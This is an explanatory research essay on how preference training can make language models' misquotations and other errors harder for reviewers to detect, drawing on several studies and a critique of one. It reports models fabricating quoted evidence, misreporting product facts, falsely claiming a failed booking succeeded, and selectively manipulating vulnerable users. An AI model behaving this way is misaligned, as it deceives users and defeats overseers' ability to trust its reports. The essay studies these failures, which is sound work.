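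Researchers could start by asking specialists and a language model to answer the same questions from the same papers. Nobody should review the drafts, because review removes the most obvious errors. Experts would then compare every cited claim with its source to find the errors that the specialists and the model made. These natural errors are better than planted ones because a researcher's idea of a typical model error may be wrong.

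The researchers should next match specialists' errors, such as reporting a result for adults that the source found only in children, with model errors of similar severity, in the same field and about equally important claims. They should match errors by how far each claim departs from its source, because matching by how subtle the errors seem would remove the difference they want to measure. They should also report detection rates for all the errors, matched or not, since models may make more of the kinds that are hard to see. Invented references need a separate count because the specialists will probably produce too few to match.

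Most passages should contain no error. Reviewers who find a mistake in every second passage will soon become more suspicious than they would be at work, and measuring false alarms requires passages without errors. Knowing that they are in a study may affect reviewers less. Godlee and colleagues found no detectable difference in performance between reviewers who knew they were taking part in an experiment and those who didn't know.

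Hiding authorship takes more than removing names, because style can reveal that a model wrote a passage. In another trial in the Peer Review Congress abstracts, journals that tried to conceal authors' identities from reviewers succeeded in only 59% of the cases analysed. Researchers should therefore ask reviewers to guess who wrote each passage. They could also have a model rewrite every passage in a uniform style and an expert confirm that the claims have not changed. Fluent prose is the likely cause if model errors are harder to catch only in the original versions, but if they are still harder to catch after rewriting, the difference comes from the errors themselves.

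The researchers would randomly assign each reviewer a reading check, an existence check or a source check. Reviewers doing an existence check should catch misquotations of real papers about as often as those who only read the text. A large difference between them would suggest a fault in the experiment, such as reviewers reading abstracts while checking that the papers exist.

Reviewers may flag more of everything in one group of passages. To allow for this, researchers could use a standard measure of the ability to tell errors from sound claims:

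d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into its position on a normal curve. A reviewer who catches 40% of errors with 10% false alarms has a d′ of about 1.0. So does one who catches 60% with 22% false alarms. The second reviewer is more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart.

The experiment would need about 350 judgments of erroneous passages in each group to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 40% from one of 30%. Two kinds of author and three checks make six groups, or 2,100 judgments. If 15% of the passages contain an error, reviewers would have to make 14,000 judgments in all, and more if the same people judge many passages. Researchers could avoid most of this work by including more errors, but this would make the reviewers unusually wary. Adding drafts that the same model wrote before its preference training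 would also test whether that training is the cause, but would require another 1,050 judgments of erroneous passages.

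## How selection by approval can hide errors

In theory, preference training should make a model's misquotations harder to catch. Reviewers reject only the errors they notice, so if training makes a model write more of what reviewers approve, the errors that remain will increasingly be the kind that reviewers miss.

People who compare two of a model's answers tend to prefer the one in which they noticed no mistake, so the reward model gives high scores both to accurate answers and to answers whose errors people overlooked. Training then makes both kinds of answer more common and answers with obvious errors less common.

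Selection by approval can hide errors even if the model neither knows that a claim is false nor wants anyone to believe it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) applies this argument to invented references, which make a claim look as well supported as real ones do to anyone who doesn't check them. In the paper's terms, a model that cites them may be reward hacking, meaning that it earns a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. The paper does not claim that the model is secretly pursuing its own goals.

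### A worked example

Suppose that 70% of a model's outputs are correct, 20% are visibly wrong and 10% are wrong in a way that reviewers can't easily see. Reviewers approve 90% of the correct outputs, 30% of the visibly wrong ones and 90% of those with hidden errors. All these numbers are invented. Out of 100 outputs, the reviewers approve 63 correct ones, 6 with visible errors and 9 with hidden errors, or 78 in total. Dividing each number by 78 gives the new mix:

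| | Correct | Visibly wrong | Hidden error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Share that reviewers approve | 90% | 30% | 90% |
| Approved outputs only | 80.8% | 7.7% | 11.5% |

The error rate has fallen from 30% to 19.2%, but hidden errors have gone from a third of all errors to 60%.

Suppose the model learns to write new outputs in these proportions, and the same reviewers read them. Before, they caught 14 of the 20 visible errors and 1 of the 10 hidden ones, a detection rate of 50%. They still catch 70% of visible errors and 10% of hidden ones, but because the mix has changed, their overall detection rate falls to 34%. The model makes fewer errors, but the average error is harder to catch. Selection alone can produce this effect, without anyone trying to hide errors.

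The detection rate falls in this way whenever reviewers approve some errors more often than others. If m is the average share of errors that they approve and v is the variance of that share across errors, then after one round of selection

new share of errors approved = m + v/m

In the example, m is 0.5 and v is 0.08, so the new share is 0.66 and the detection rate is 34%. The variance can't be negative, so selection never makes the remaining errors easier to catch for the reviewers who did the selecting.

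If reviewers approve all errors equally often, the variance is zero and selection changes nothing. So if readers could not tell from the text alone which claims misreport their sources, their approval could not select for subtler misquotations. But readers can sometimes tell. In the made-up sentence about zinc, a reader who saw from the reference list that Brown's paper was about a skin disease might well become suspicious. Selection would remove such cases and leave misquotations of papers whose titles fit the claim.

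A second round of selection would leave 2.7% of outputs with visible errors and 12.2% with hidden ones, and the detection rate would be 21%. After many rounds, visible errors would almost disappear, but hidden errors would level off at 12.5% because reviewers approve them exactly as often as correct outputs.

Real training changes the model itself instead of filtering a fixed set of outputs, and it usually penalizes drifting from the starting model, which limits how far the mix of outputs can shift. The model may also learn to avoid hidden errors for other reasons, or learn to make new ones.

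### When reviewers open the sources

The result depends on what the reviewers check. Suppose they compare each claim with its source and approve only 10% of hidden errors instead of 90%. The approved outputs are then 90% correct, 8.6% visibly wrong and 1.4% wrong in a hidden way. Hidden errors have fallen from a third of all errors to a seventh. A later reader who does not open the sources would catch 61% of the remaining errors, up from 50% before selection, so selection now makes errors easier to detect instead of harder.

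The reviewers who did the source checks still find the remaining errors slightly harder to catch. Their detection rate falls from 77% to 73%, as the formula implies. Whether training hides errors from a particular reader therefore depends on how that reader's checks compare with those of the people who gave the feedback.

Checking sources takes a lot of work, but even a few checks would help. In this example, checking the sources of one output in six would be enough to stop hidden errors from growing as a share of all outputs. Reviewers would have to check three in four to stop hidden errors from growing as a share of all errors.

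Checking that references exist would make invented ones rarer, so a larger share of the remaining errors would be detectable only by checking the cited sources.

### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically what a model learns from people who cannot see everything that matters. In one example, an AI assistant installs software while a reviewer sees only a log. If an installation fails, the log shows an error, unless the assistant has added a command that discards error messages. When the log doesn't mention a program, the reviewer can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install it. If the reviewer thinks a hidden failure is unlikely enough, they prefer this log to one with an error, and training teaches the assistant to discard the messages.

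With citations, a reviewer who does only a reading check sees the text but not the cited works. In the formal model, such a reviewer imagines the situations that could have produced what they see, and averages the value of each, weighted by how likely it seems:

apparent value = sum of (probability the reviewer gives a situation × its true value)

Ordinary preference training treats the reviewer's choices as if they reflected how good the answers are, so the reward model learns how good they look to the reviewer. Two answers that look equally good receive the same score, even if only one describes its source correctly.

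An accurate answer can even lose to an inaccurate one. Suppose a cautious claim about zinc is worth 2 points and the reviewer knows it to be true. A bolder claim would be worth 3 points if the cited study supported it, but the study doesn't, so its true value is −3. A reviewer who has not opened the study and thinks there is a 90% chance that it supports the claim will value the bold claim at

0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−3) = 2.4

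and prefer it. A more sceptical reviewer would choose the cautious claim, but only if they put the chance of support below five in six.

The main theorem compares the behaviour that looks best to the reviewer with the behaviour that is best. The first has higher apparent value but lower true value, so the reviewer must overestimate its results more, underestimate them less, or both. Lang and colleagues call increased overestimation *deceptive inflation* when it is harmful. The bold claim about zinc is an example. Despite the name, the formal definition involves only the reviewer's mistakes and the resulting scores, so it applies even to a model with no intentions.

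They use the term *overjustification* for reducing underestimation in a harmful way, by proving that the work is good at the expense of the work itself. Their example is a PhD student who has one hour a week with an advisor and spends all of it describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. A writer who attaches five references to a claim that needs only one may be doing something similar.

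The theorem rests on strong assumptions. It assumes one reviewer with fixed values, who weighs probabilities as described and tends to choose the option with the higher apparent value. It also assumes that the training system has unlimited comparisons and finds the highest-scoring behaviour, and that the situation fully determines what the reviewer sees. Finally, it assumes that the reviewer doesn't know how the model tends to behave. If they knew this exactly and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true value would be equal on average and the problem would disappear. Experienced reviewers may gain some of this knowledge by learning which kinds of claim a model tends to get wrong.

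The theorem compares the best-looking behaviour with an ideal, not a model before training with the same model afterwards. A model could become more accurate in training, and its errors could become easier to spot, while it still fell short of that ideal in the way the theorem describes. The theorem shows that approval is the wrong target when reviewers can't see everything, but not how much harm this does. Wen and colleagues tried to measure the harm by testing reviewers on outputs from before and after preference training.

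### Whether people reward unsupported citations

If the argument applies to citations, we would expect people to reward at least some citations that do not support the text. The most direct evidence comes from *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers set up a website where people could ask two anonymous models with web search a question and vote for the better answer. In seven weeks, they collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from users in 136 countries. Users tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more citations.

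For about 780 conversations, the researchers then downloaded the cited pages and had a language model judge whether each page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. They added the number of citations of each kind to a statistical model of the votes. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones.

In the earlier formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B, each coefficient is the amount a one-unit lead in one kind of citation adds to the difference between the two scores. A unit is a rescaled difference in counts, not one extra citation. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, a one-unit lead in supporting citations raises an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to 57.1%, and the same lead in irrelevant citations raises it to 56.8%. This approach follows Arena, which used it to separate the effects of length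 and formatting from the quality of chatbots' answers.

Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations. If so, a reward model trained on such votes would probably not learn to distinguish between them either. But the researchers stress that the coefficients are associations, so they do not show that adding an irrelevant citation would win an answer more votes. Users may prefer thorough answers, which may also contain more citations of both kinds. The sample is also much smaller than the 12,000 votes suggest, and a model assigned its labels, although experts checked some of them.

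Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. If users had looked only at the number of citations, these should have helped as much as the others. Users may have noticed some of the contradictions, or there may have been too few of these citations for the analysis to detect an effect.

An older study shows that people can rate answers highly even when the citations are poor. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang had people evaluate four early AI search engines' answers to 1,450 questions. The raters scored how fluent and useful each answer was before they saw its citations, then checked the citations against the cited pages. On average, 74.5% of the citations supported their sentences. Bing Chat had the most accurate citations (89.5%) and the lowest score for usefulness, while YouChat had the least accurate (63.6%) and the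 highest usefulness score.

Across the four systems, the correlation between citation accuracy and perceived usefulness was −0.96, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Four averages are very little data, though, and the usefulness scores ranged only from 4.34 to 4.62 out of 5. Liu, Zhang and Liang suspect that systems with accurate citations often copied sentences from web pages, which were well supported but did not always answer the question. They do not think the trade-off is inevitable. The study illustrates how little usefulness ratings reveal about citations, but it is weaker evidence of how training changes citations.

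People also seem to penalize visible faults more than factual ones. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), people preferred more assertive answers, and an answer's assertiveness affected how they marked its errors. The paper also found preliminary evidence that preference training makes models more assertive. If assertive wording makes readers overlook errors, preference training could make a misquotation harder to spot without changing its content.

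### Biases that reward models add

Reward models' preferences can differ from people's. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested how reward models respond to length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one of these features while changing as little else as possible. Four reward models and a group of people then chose between the exaggerated and plainer versions.

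On average, the features had a weak negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) but a moderate positive one with a reward model's (+0.36). For vagueness and jargon, the reward models' choices differed from the majority of people's more than half the time. The reward models may have amplified small imbalances in the training data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time.

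Vagueness matters most here. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may escape criticism because they are harder to prove wrong. Even with the study open, a reader would find it harder to fault the claim that it "supports the benefits of zinc" than the claim that it found colds were 30% shorter with zinc. Training with a reward model that scores vague claims higher could therefore make misquotations harder to confirm, even for readers who check the source.

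Citations were not among the five features, but *From Lists to Emojis* reports that preference models also favour answers with links, and that adding less than 1% of biased data to the training set can create a significant bias. More citations don't always earn a higher score, however. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) tested four models as judges, none of which could open the cited sources. All four favoured more varied citations, more strongly than people did. But Skywork, the only one trained specifically as a reward model, was 12.8 percentage points less likely to choose an answer with more citations. Developers therefore can't assume that a bias in people's votes will carry over unchanged to the reward model.

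Further training can reduce some of these biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models on examples in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was the worse one. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell most for vagueness and jargon, but rose slightly for lists and flattery. This training brings the reward models closer to people's judgements, so it cannot help with errors that people miss.

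### Objections

*Human authors also depend on approval.* Editors and reviewers decide which papers get published, and authors learn from experience what gets accepted. Nothing in the worked example is specific to machines, and the PhD student who overexplains responds to the same incentive as the model. Preference training may therefore make models no more prone to hidden errors than a career in publishing makes people.

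The difference, if there is one, is probably a matter of degree. Authors receive perhaps a few dozen reviews in a career, and most concern methods and conclusions rather than citations. Preference training can draw on many thousands of comparisons and adjusts the model directly, so even a slight bias can add up. If reviewers approve 90% of hidden errors and 89% of visible ones, one round of selection barely changes the ratio of hidden to visible errors, but a hundred rounds would triple it. Training does not consist of separate rounds like this, so the calculation shows only that weak selection can matter if there is enough of it.

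Approval can also push people toward accuracy when someone checks their sources. A lawyer whom the other side catches misdescribing a case has good reason to be more careful next time. Most journal authors get less of this correction because their reviewers rarely open the sources.

*Approval training removes errors too.* In the worked example, the missed-error rate falls from 15% to 12.7%, so a reader who checks the selected outputs as carefully as before ends up with fewer errors, even though each one is harder to catch. If visible errors stayed at 7.7%, this reader would be worse off only if hidden errors rose above about 14% of outputs.

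But this benefit depends on the reader staying careful. Visible errors are also a warning that a text is unreliable. If the reader stops checking because the outputs look cleaner, all the errors get through, and their rate of 19.2% is higher than the 15% that a careful reader missed before training. This is a realistic worry because people have been found to trust answers more when they have citations, even random ones.

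*Developers also train models on answers that a program can check.* A wrong answer to a math problem gets no reward in this training, however convincing it looks. Developers could likewise have a program look up each reference and penalise the ones that don't exist. This would greatly weaken the argument that selection by approval hides invented references, but it wouldn't reward a model for describing real works accurately.

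To detect misquotations, a program would have to judge whether a source supports a claim, and automatic checkers disagree widely about this. Training a model against one checker would favour the errors that checker misses. People might easily spot those errors, since programs and people overlook different things. If the checker is good at finding the misquotations that people miss, misquotations could become rarer and the remaining ones easier for people to catch.

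## Experiments on reviewers before and after preference training

Wen and colleagues tested the selection argument by having human reviewers judge the same language model's outputs before and after training. The share of wrong outputs that the reviewers caught fell by 18 to 24 percentage points, while the model became no more accurate. Other researchers later found that the model had trained on stories with most of the text missing in the part of the experiment closest to checking citations. The result is therefore good evidence about training where nobody can check the facts, but much weaker evidence about training where the model and its judge can check them.

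### The tasks and the reviewers

In the reading task, the model answered a question about a long story or article by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. Three to five readers with no time limit had determined the right answer, and the other option was the most tempting wrong one. The texts average about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. A wrong argument resembles a quotation error because it contains claims about a text's content and often includes quotes from it.

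In the programming task, the model wrote Python programs to solve assigned problems. Each problem came with an average of 34 tests, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

Wen and colleagues used two small models, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. They first trained each model to imitate good answers, which produced the "before" version, and then trained that version further with a reward to produce the "after" version. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the reward step from the rest of the training.

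For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on 8,525 human evaluations of arguments about such questions, and the other on 38,716 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask questions and compare two models' answers.

Wen and colleagues did not have enough human evaluations of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the programming model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. Strictly speaking, this is not preference training. They chose this reward to imitate a hurried reviewer, because people in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The reward's correlation with reviewers' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between reviewers.

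The 35 people who judged the arguments were freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. The researchers had used a practice round to drop applicants who were careless or blindly agreed with the model. Reviewers had three minutes for each argument and ten for each program, and could run their own tests on the programs. They judged both versions' outputs for 250 questions in each setup, without knowing which version had produced an output. Nobody saw the same question twice. A reviewer who was unsure counted as not approving.

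The full text was on the screen beside each argument. Reading it at an ordinary speed of 250 words a minute would take 15 minutes, so the reviewers had a fifth of the time they needed to check the argument against it.

### How many errors the reviewers caught

The share of wrong outputs that reviewers approved, which Wen and colleagues call the "false positive rate", is one minus the detection rate.

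| Setup | Wrong outputs approved | Detection rate | Wrong judgements, all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from evaluations of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 59.0% → 34.9% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, reward from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% → 70.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, reward from two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 70.4% → 52.1% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The first two columns of figures cover only questions that both versions got wrong, so that one version's errors wouldn't seem harder to catch just because it had failed on harder questions. Each setup probably had about 100 such questions, since the researchers drew 200 of the 250 from questions that the versions had either both got right or both got wrong, and balanced the two groups. At that sample size, each drop in the detection rate has a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way, so the size of the effect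 is uncertain, though it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three setups, so more errors got past the reviewers after training. In the worked example of selection by approval, by contrast, fewer errors got past them because the model made fewer.

The reviewers had not simply become more lenient. With the Chatbot Arena reward, approval rose by 9.4 points and wrong judgements by 7.4 points, while the share of correct answers fell by 1.8 points. Every wrong judgement is either an approved error or a rejected correct answer, which means that

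wrong outputs approved = (approval rate + rate of wrong judgements − share correct) / 2

as a share of all outputs. This share rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points, which is almost the whole increase in approval. For every 100 answers, reviewers approved about nine more wrong ones and no more correct ones. More lenient reviewers would have approved more of both.

The reviewers put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's output. They used the full three minutes for arguments from both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the reviewers in the two story setups, and for nine of the ten programmers. After training with the reward based on evaluations of arguments, 58.5% of all judgements were wrong, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

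### What made the wrong outputs convincing

Both versions invented evidence for wrong answers, but the starting model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or made no sense. One question was about the effects of redirecting funds to open-access journals. The trained model supported the wrong answer with what looked like quotations from the article, containing many figures for the economic benefit to Britain, the United States and Australia. Wen and colleagues describe this evidence as fabricated. The reviewer accepted the answer, citing the statistics "in the article".

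Other arguments quoted real sentences selectively, which is harder to expose because a reviewer who searches for the sentences will find them. The trained model also contradicted itself less. The starting model might begin by defending answer A and end by defending answer B, which revealed the error even to someone who had not read the story.

The starting model's wrong programs typically failed a reviewer's first test. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of a reviewer's three to five tests, even though its training did not include those tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the reviewer tried but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program. The trained model's code was also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex branching. Reviewers who could not follow the logic had to rely on their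 tests.

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness instead. Accuracy improved, and reviewers' approval of wrong outputs rose much less than with the flawed rewards. The arguments about stories were generally unconvincing, so reviewers often chose "unsure". Reviewers of programs became more confident and better calibrated. This is the best evidence in the study that the flawed rewards, not additional training itself, made errors harder to catch.

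The researchers adapted an automatic detection method that looks for signs of wrong answers in a model's internal activity. It did little better than chance, although it had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs.

### The missing text

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that the training setup may have produced much of this effect. When they repeated the story task with the Chatbot Arena reward, their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The original starting model already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

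A possible explanation is in the code, which cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it judged that 86% to 88% did not. The reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. According to their post on ICLR's blog, the original paper mentions neither limitation.

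In most cases, then, the model could not derive the right answer, and the reward model could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Arguing more persuasively was almost the only way to raise the score, so it is unsurprising that accuracy did not change.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story. This required a newer language model, Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts. They also asked it to reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to 50%.

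To separate these changes, they kept the newer model and the new instructions but took most of the story away again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story clearly mattered a lot. However, the pattern they had set out to explain, rising reward with falling accuracy, did not return. Their summary attributes that pattern entirely to the missing text, but this result does not fully support that explanation, because the newer model or the new instructions were enough to remove the pattern. The original fall in accuracy was also only about two points, so its absence in another run does not prove much.

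The critique's largest gap is that it does not include a repeat of the human study. The retrained model still got 28% of its answers wrong, and nobody showed those answers to reviewers. These errors could be as hard to catch as those in the original experiment, or harder.

Even so, fewer errors might reach the reader after training. Suppose reviewers miss 46.7% of errors before training and 70.2% after it, as in the original experiment with this reward. Before training, 51 answers in 100 are wrong and reviewers miss about 24 of them. After training, 28 are wrong and reviewers miss about 20. Reviewers would have to miss more than 85% of the remaining errors for more to reach the reader than before training. With these miss rates, the experiment would support the popular claim that training makes errors both rarer and harder to spot.

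The programming task had a milder form of the same fault. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that reviewers found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain this model, and they have less reason to think the fault explains the result.

### Limited supervision as a design choice

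Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the supervision deliberately. They withheld the article from the reward model to imitate people who have too little time to check every answer against a long article. They added that common training software also cuts texts short, and that they had never instructed the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

The reply is more convincing for the reward model than for the model being trained. People who rate cited answers often do not open the sources, and voters in Search Arena seemed to reward irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones, so a judge that sees only the argument imitates them fairly well. A writer that has seen a tenth of the text resembles a language model that cites papers from memory, or a person who has read only the abstract, but it poorly imitates a model that has just retrieved the whole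 paper.

The appendix also complicates the critique. If accuracy improved when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, and if that run used the same settings, the shortened stories cannot have prevented all learning. The reward model's lack of information would then be a larger part of the problem than the writer's.

The experiments still support the claim that, when neither the writer nor the judge can check the facts, training can make wrong arguments more persuasive to people who have the source but too little time to read it. The programming result is still evidence of what happens when a model trains against a quick check that resembles the reviewers' own. How much harder errors become to catch when the judge is better informed remains an open question.

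Neither task compares a model with human authors. Reviewers caught 30% of the trained model's errors in one of the story setups, but they might have caught the same share of a skilled human debater's errors. The experiment therefore bears on the third of the four claims, about cause, but not on the second, about people and models.

### Models that have the facts

A shopping experiment helps to separate the writer's ignorance from the judge's. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave an AI assistant a table of product features that the customer could not see. The customer might ask, for example, which of three televisions had 8K resolution. In some scenarios the table showed that the cheapest product had the feature, in others it showed that the product lacked it, and in the rest it did not include that information.

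The researchers compared Llama-3-8B before and after it had trained for customers' immediate satisfaction. The figures show how often it claimed that the product had the feature:

| What the table showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The last row matters most for the dispute over the stories. The model had the correct information and misreported it about two-thirds of the time, so the effect does not require the writer to be ignorant. It seems to be enough that the judge cannot see the facts. Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model "believed" from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that training had made the model report these beliefs less faithfully more than it had confused the model about the products.

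The table serves the same purpose as a cited source, so these false claims resemble quotation errors. But the effect was much weaker on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios for AI assistants, where unsupported claims rose by about 9 points, compared with 56 in the shopping task. Another language model did the labelling, and people who labelled the same kinds of misleading language agreed with each other only slightly. The sizes of these changes are therefore less certain than their direction.

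The trained models came from the same team's earlier paper, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which also tested them with people. During training, a larger language model played the customer and compared the assistant's answers. In one version, it gave feedback right after the conversation. In the other, it first received some information about how the purchase had turned out. Two hundred people then each shopped with one of the resulting assistants, rated it, found out whether their purchase met their needs, and rated it again.

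| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Share of buyers' decisions regretted | 64% | 23% |

Right after the conversation, people could not tell the better assistant from the worse one. Ratings from people who used the assistant trained on immediate feedback did not correlate significantly with how well the purchase served them, while ratings from people who used the other assistant did.

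This comparison isolates the effect of what the judge knew. Learning the outcome of a purchase is like opening the cited source. As the selection argument predicts, the assistant whose judge had learned the outcome was more accurate, and it was no less popular. The comparison doesn't directly test whether training made errors harder to catch, because no group used an untrained assistant.

People may not firmly hold even the preferences they express. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped the choices of people who had compared two texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. In a separate experiment, Wu corrupted the labels used to train reward models. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the strength of the reward signal, but accuracy on the usual test for reward models hardly changed. With half the labels corrupted, picking the outputs with the highest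 scores worked no better than picking at random, although the scores kept rising.

Random mistakes of this kind would not in themselves favour hidden errors over visible ones, because they would make both equally likely to be rewarded. Wu's result does show that a developer may be unable to tell from a rising reward whether the outputs are improving.

### Training on feedback from users

Developers can also collect feedback from users, such as a thumbs up or down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on feedback from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Carroll also worked on the critique of the story experiment.

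In one scenario, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the assistant mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations, it acted as if it had never tried to book, or suggested that the trip might be a bad idea.

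The researchers built the users to respond this way, so the experiment cannot show how often real people would reward such lies. It does show how quickly a model that begins with safety training can learn to tell them. As in the shopping task, the assistant had facts that the person giving the feedback lacked.

When the researchers made only 2% of users in therapy-like conversations vulnerable to manipulation, the model learned to recognise these users from details in their background. It encouraged their harmful plans and behaved normally with everyone else. Even careful reviewers might miss this behaviour because they would rarely see it. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often didn't detect a problem either. Filtering the training data with another language model helped in some cases, but in others it led to subtler manipulation.

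Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that training on user feedback has caused this in real products. But they doubt that the story experiment shows how strong the incentive is when a developer trains on the judgements of paid raters. The distinction matters for citations because a paid rater can have instructions, time and access to the sources, whereas a user who clicks thumbs up or down usually has only the answer.

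### Truthfulness and refusals in older models

Researchers who compare a model's truthfulness only before and after the whole training process may attribute to preference training a change that another step caused. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested four small models on 817 multiple-choice questions designed to catch common misconceptions. After training on a widely used set of human preferences, accuracy was 25% lower on average. But most of the drop occurred in the supervised step, when the models learned to imitate the preferred answers, before any reward or comparison was used.

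Wen and colleagues began measuring after the supervised step, so that step cannot have caused their results. A multiple-choice test also measures only how often a model is wrong, not whether a reader would notice the errors.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) examined how errors changed across several families of models. Early models often avoided questions. Larger models, which had also received more training on instructions and human feedback, more often gave answers that seemed sensible but were wrong. Zhou and colleagues found no range of easy questions on which the newer models made either no errors or only errors that people could spot. The computational linguist Pablo Haya Coll told Science Media Centre Spain that the newer models are more often correct but also more prone to serious errors that go unnoticed,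 because they tend to answer rather than decline.

Reviewers can miss more errors even when each error is no harder to notice. In an invented example, an early model answers 60 out of 100 questions and gets 20 of them wrong, while a later one answers all 100 and gets 30 wrong. If reviewers catch half of the errors in both cases, they miss 10 from the early model and 15 from the later one. The models Zhou and colleagues compared differed in size and data as well as in training, so the study cannot isolate the effect of human feedback. It does identify a drawback of training models to answer more often: a plausible wrong answer lacks the warning a refusal gives that the model may not know.

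## What a reviewer-based score measures when errors are missed

Many evaluations of language models ask reviewers to flag errors and then report the share of items flagged. This share depends on the reviewers as well as on the text. The formula given earlier for automatic checkers applies equally to people:

reported rate = true error rate × detection rate + (1 − true error rate) × false alarm rate

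The score is the sum of the errors that reviewers catch and the sound items they flag by mistake. It does not include the errors they miss.

In an invented example, 17% of the claims in human text misreport their sources, and reviewers catch half of these errors. In a model's text, 9% of the claims are wrong, and reviewers catch a fifth of them. Reviewers flag no correct claims in either text.

| | Human text | Model text | Human rate ÷ model rate |
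|---|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 17% | 9% | 1.9 |
| Detection rate | 50% | 20% | |
| Reported rate | 8.5% | 1.8% | 4.7 |
| Missed-error rate | 8.5% | 7.2% | 1.2 |

The model makes about half as many errors as people, but the reported rates make it look almost five times as accurate. Only 15% fewer errors get past the reviewers with the model than with people.

The fewer errors reviewers catch in the model's text, the better the model scores. If they caught only 5% of its errors, they would report an error rate of 0.45%, about one nineteenth of the rate they report for the human text. Yet 8.55% of the model's claims would be missed errors, slightly more than in the human text. The model's text has the higher rate of missed errors whenever reviewers catch less than about 5.6% of its errors.

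The 17% is close to the measured rate for medical journals, but the detection rates are made up.

False alarms push the score the other way. If reviewers also flag 5% of sound claims, they flag 12.65% of all claims in the human text and 6.35% in the model's. The ratio is 2.0, which is close to the true 1.9 only by coincidence. About 72% of the flags on the model's text are false alarms, and these offset most of the errors that reviewers missed.

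Whether a score is too high or too low depends on how many wrong answers the reviewer accepts and how many right ones it rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. The error rate measured with this judge is correct only if exactly 25% of the answers are wrong. It is too low if more of them are wrong and too high if fewer are.

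### Correcting the score

An evaluator who knows the reviewers' detection and false alarm rates can work backwards to the true error rate:

true error rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) developed it for medical tests, which also miss some cases and raise false alarms. Researchers now apply it to AI judges too, as in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026).

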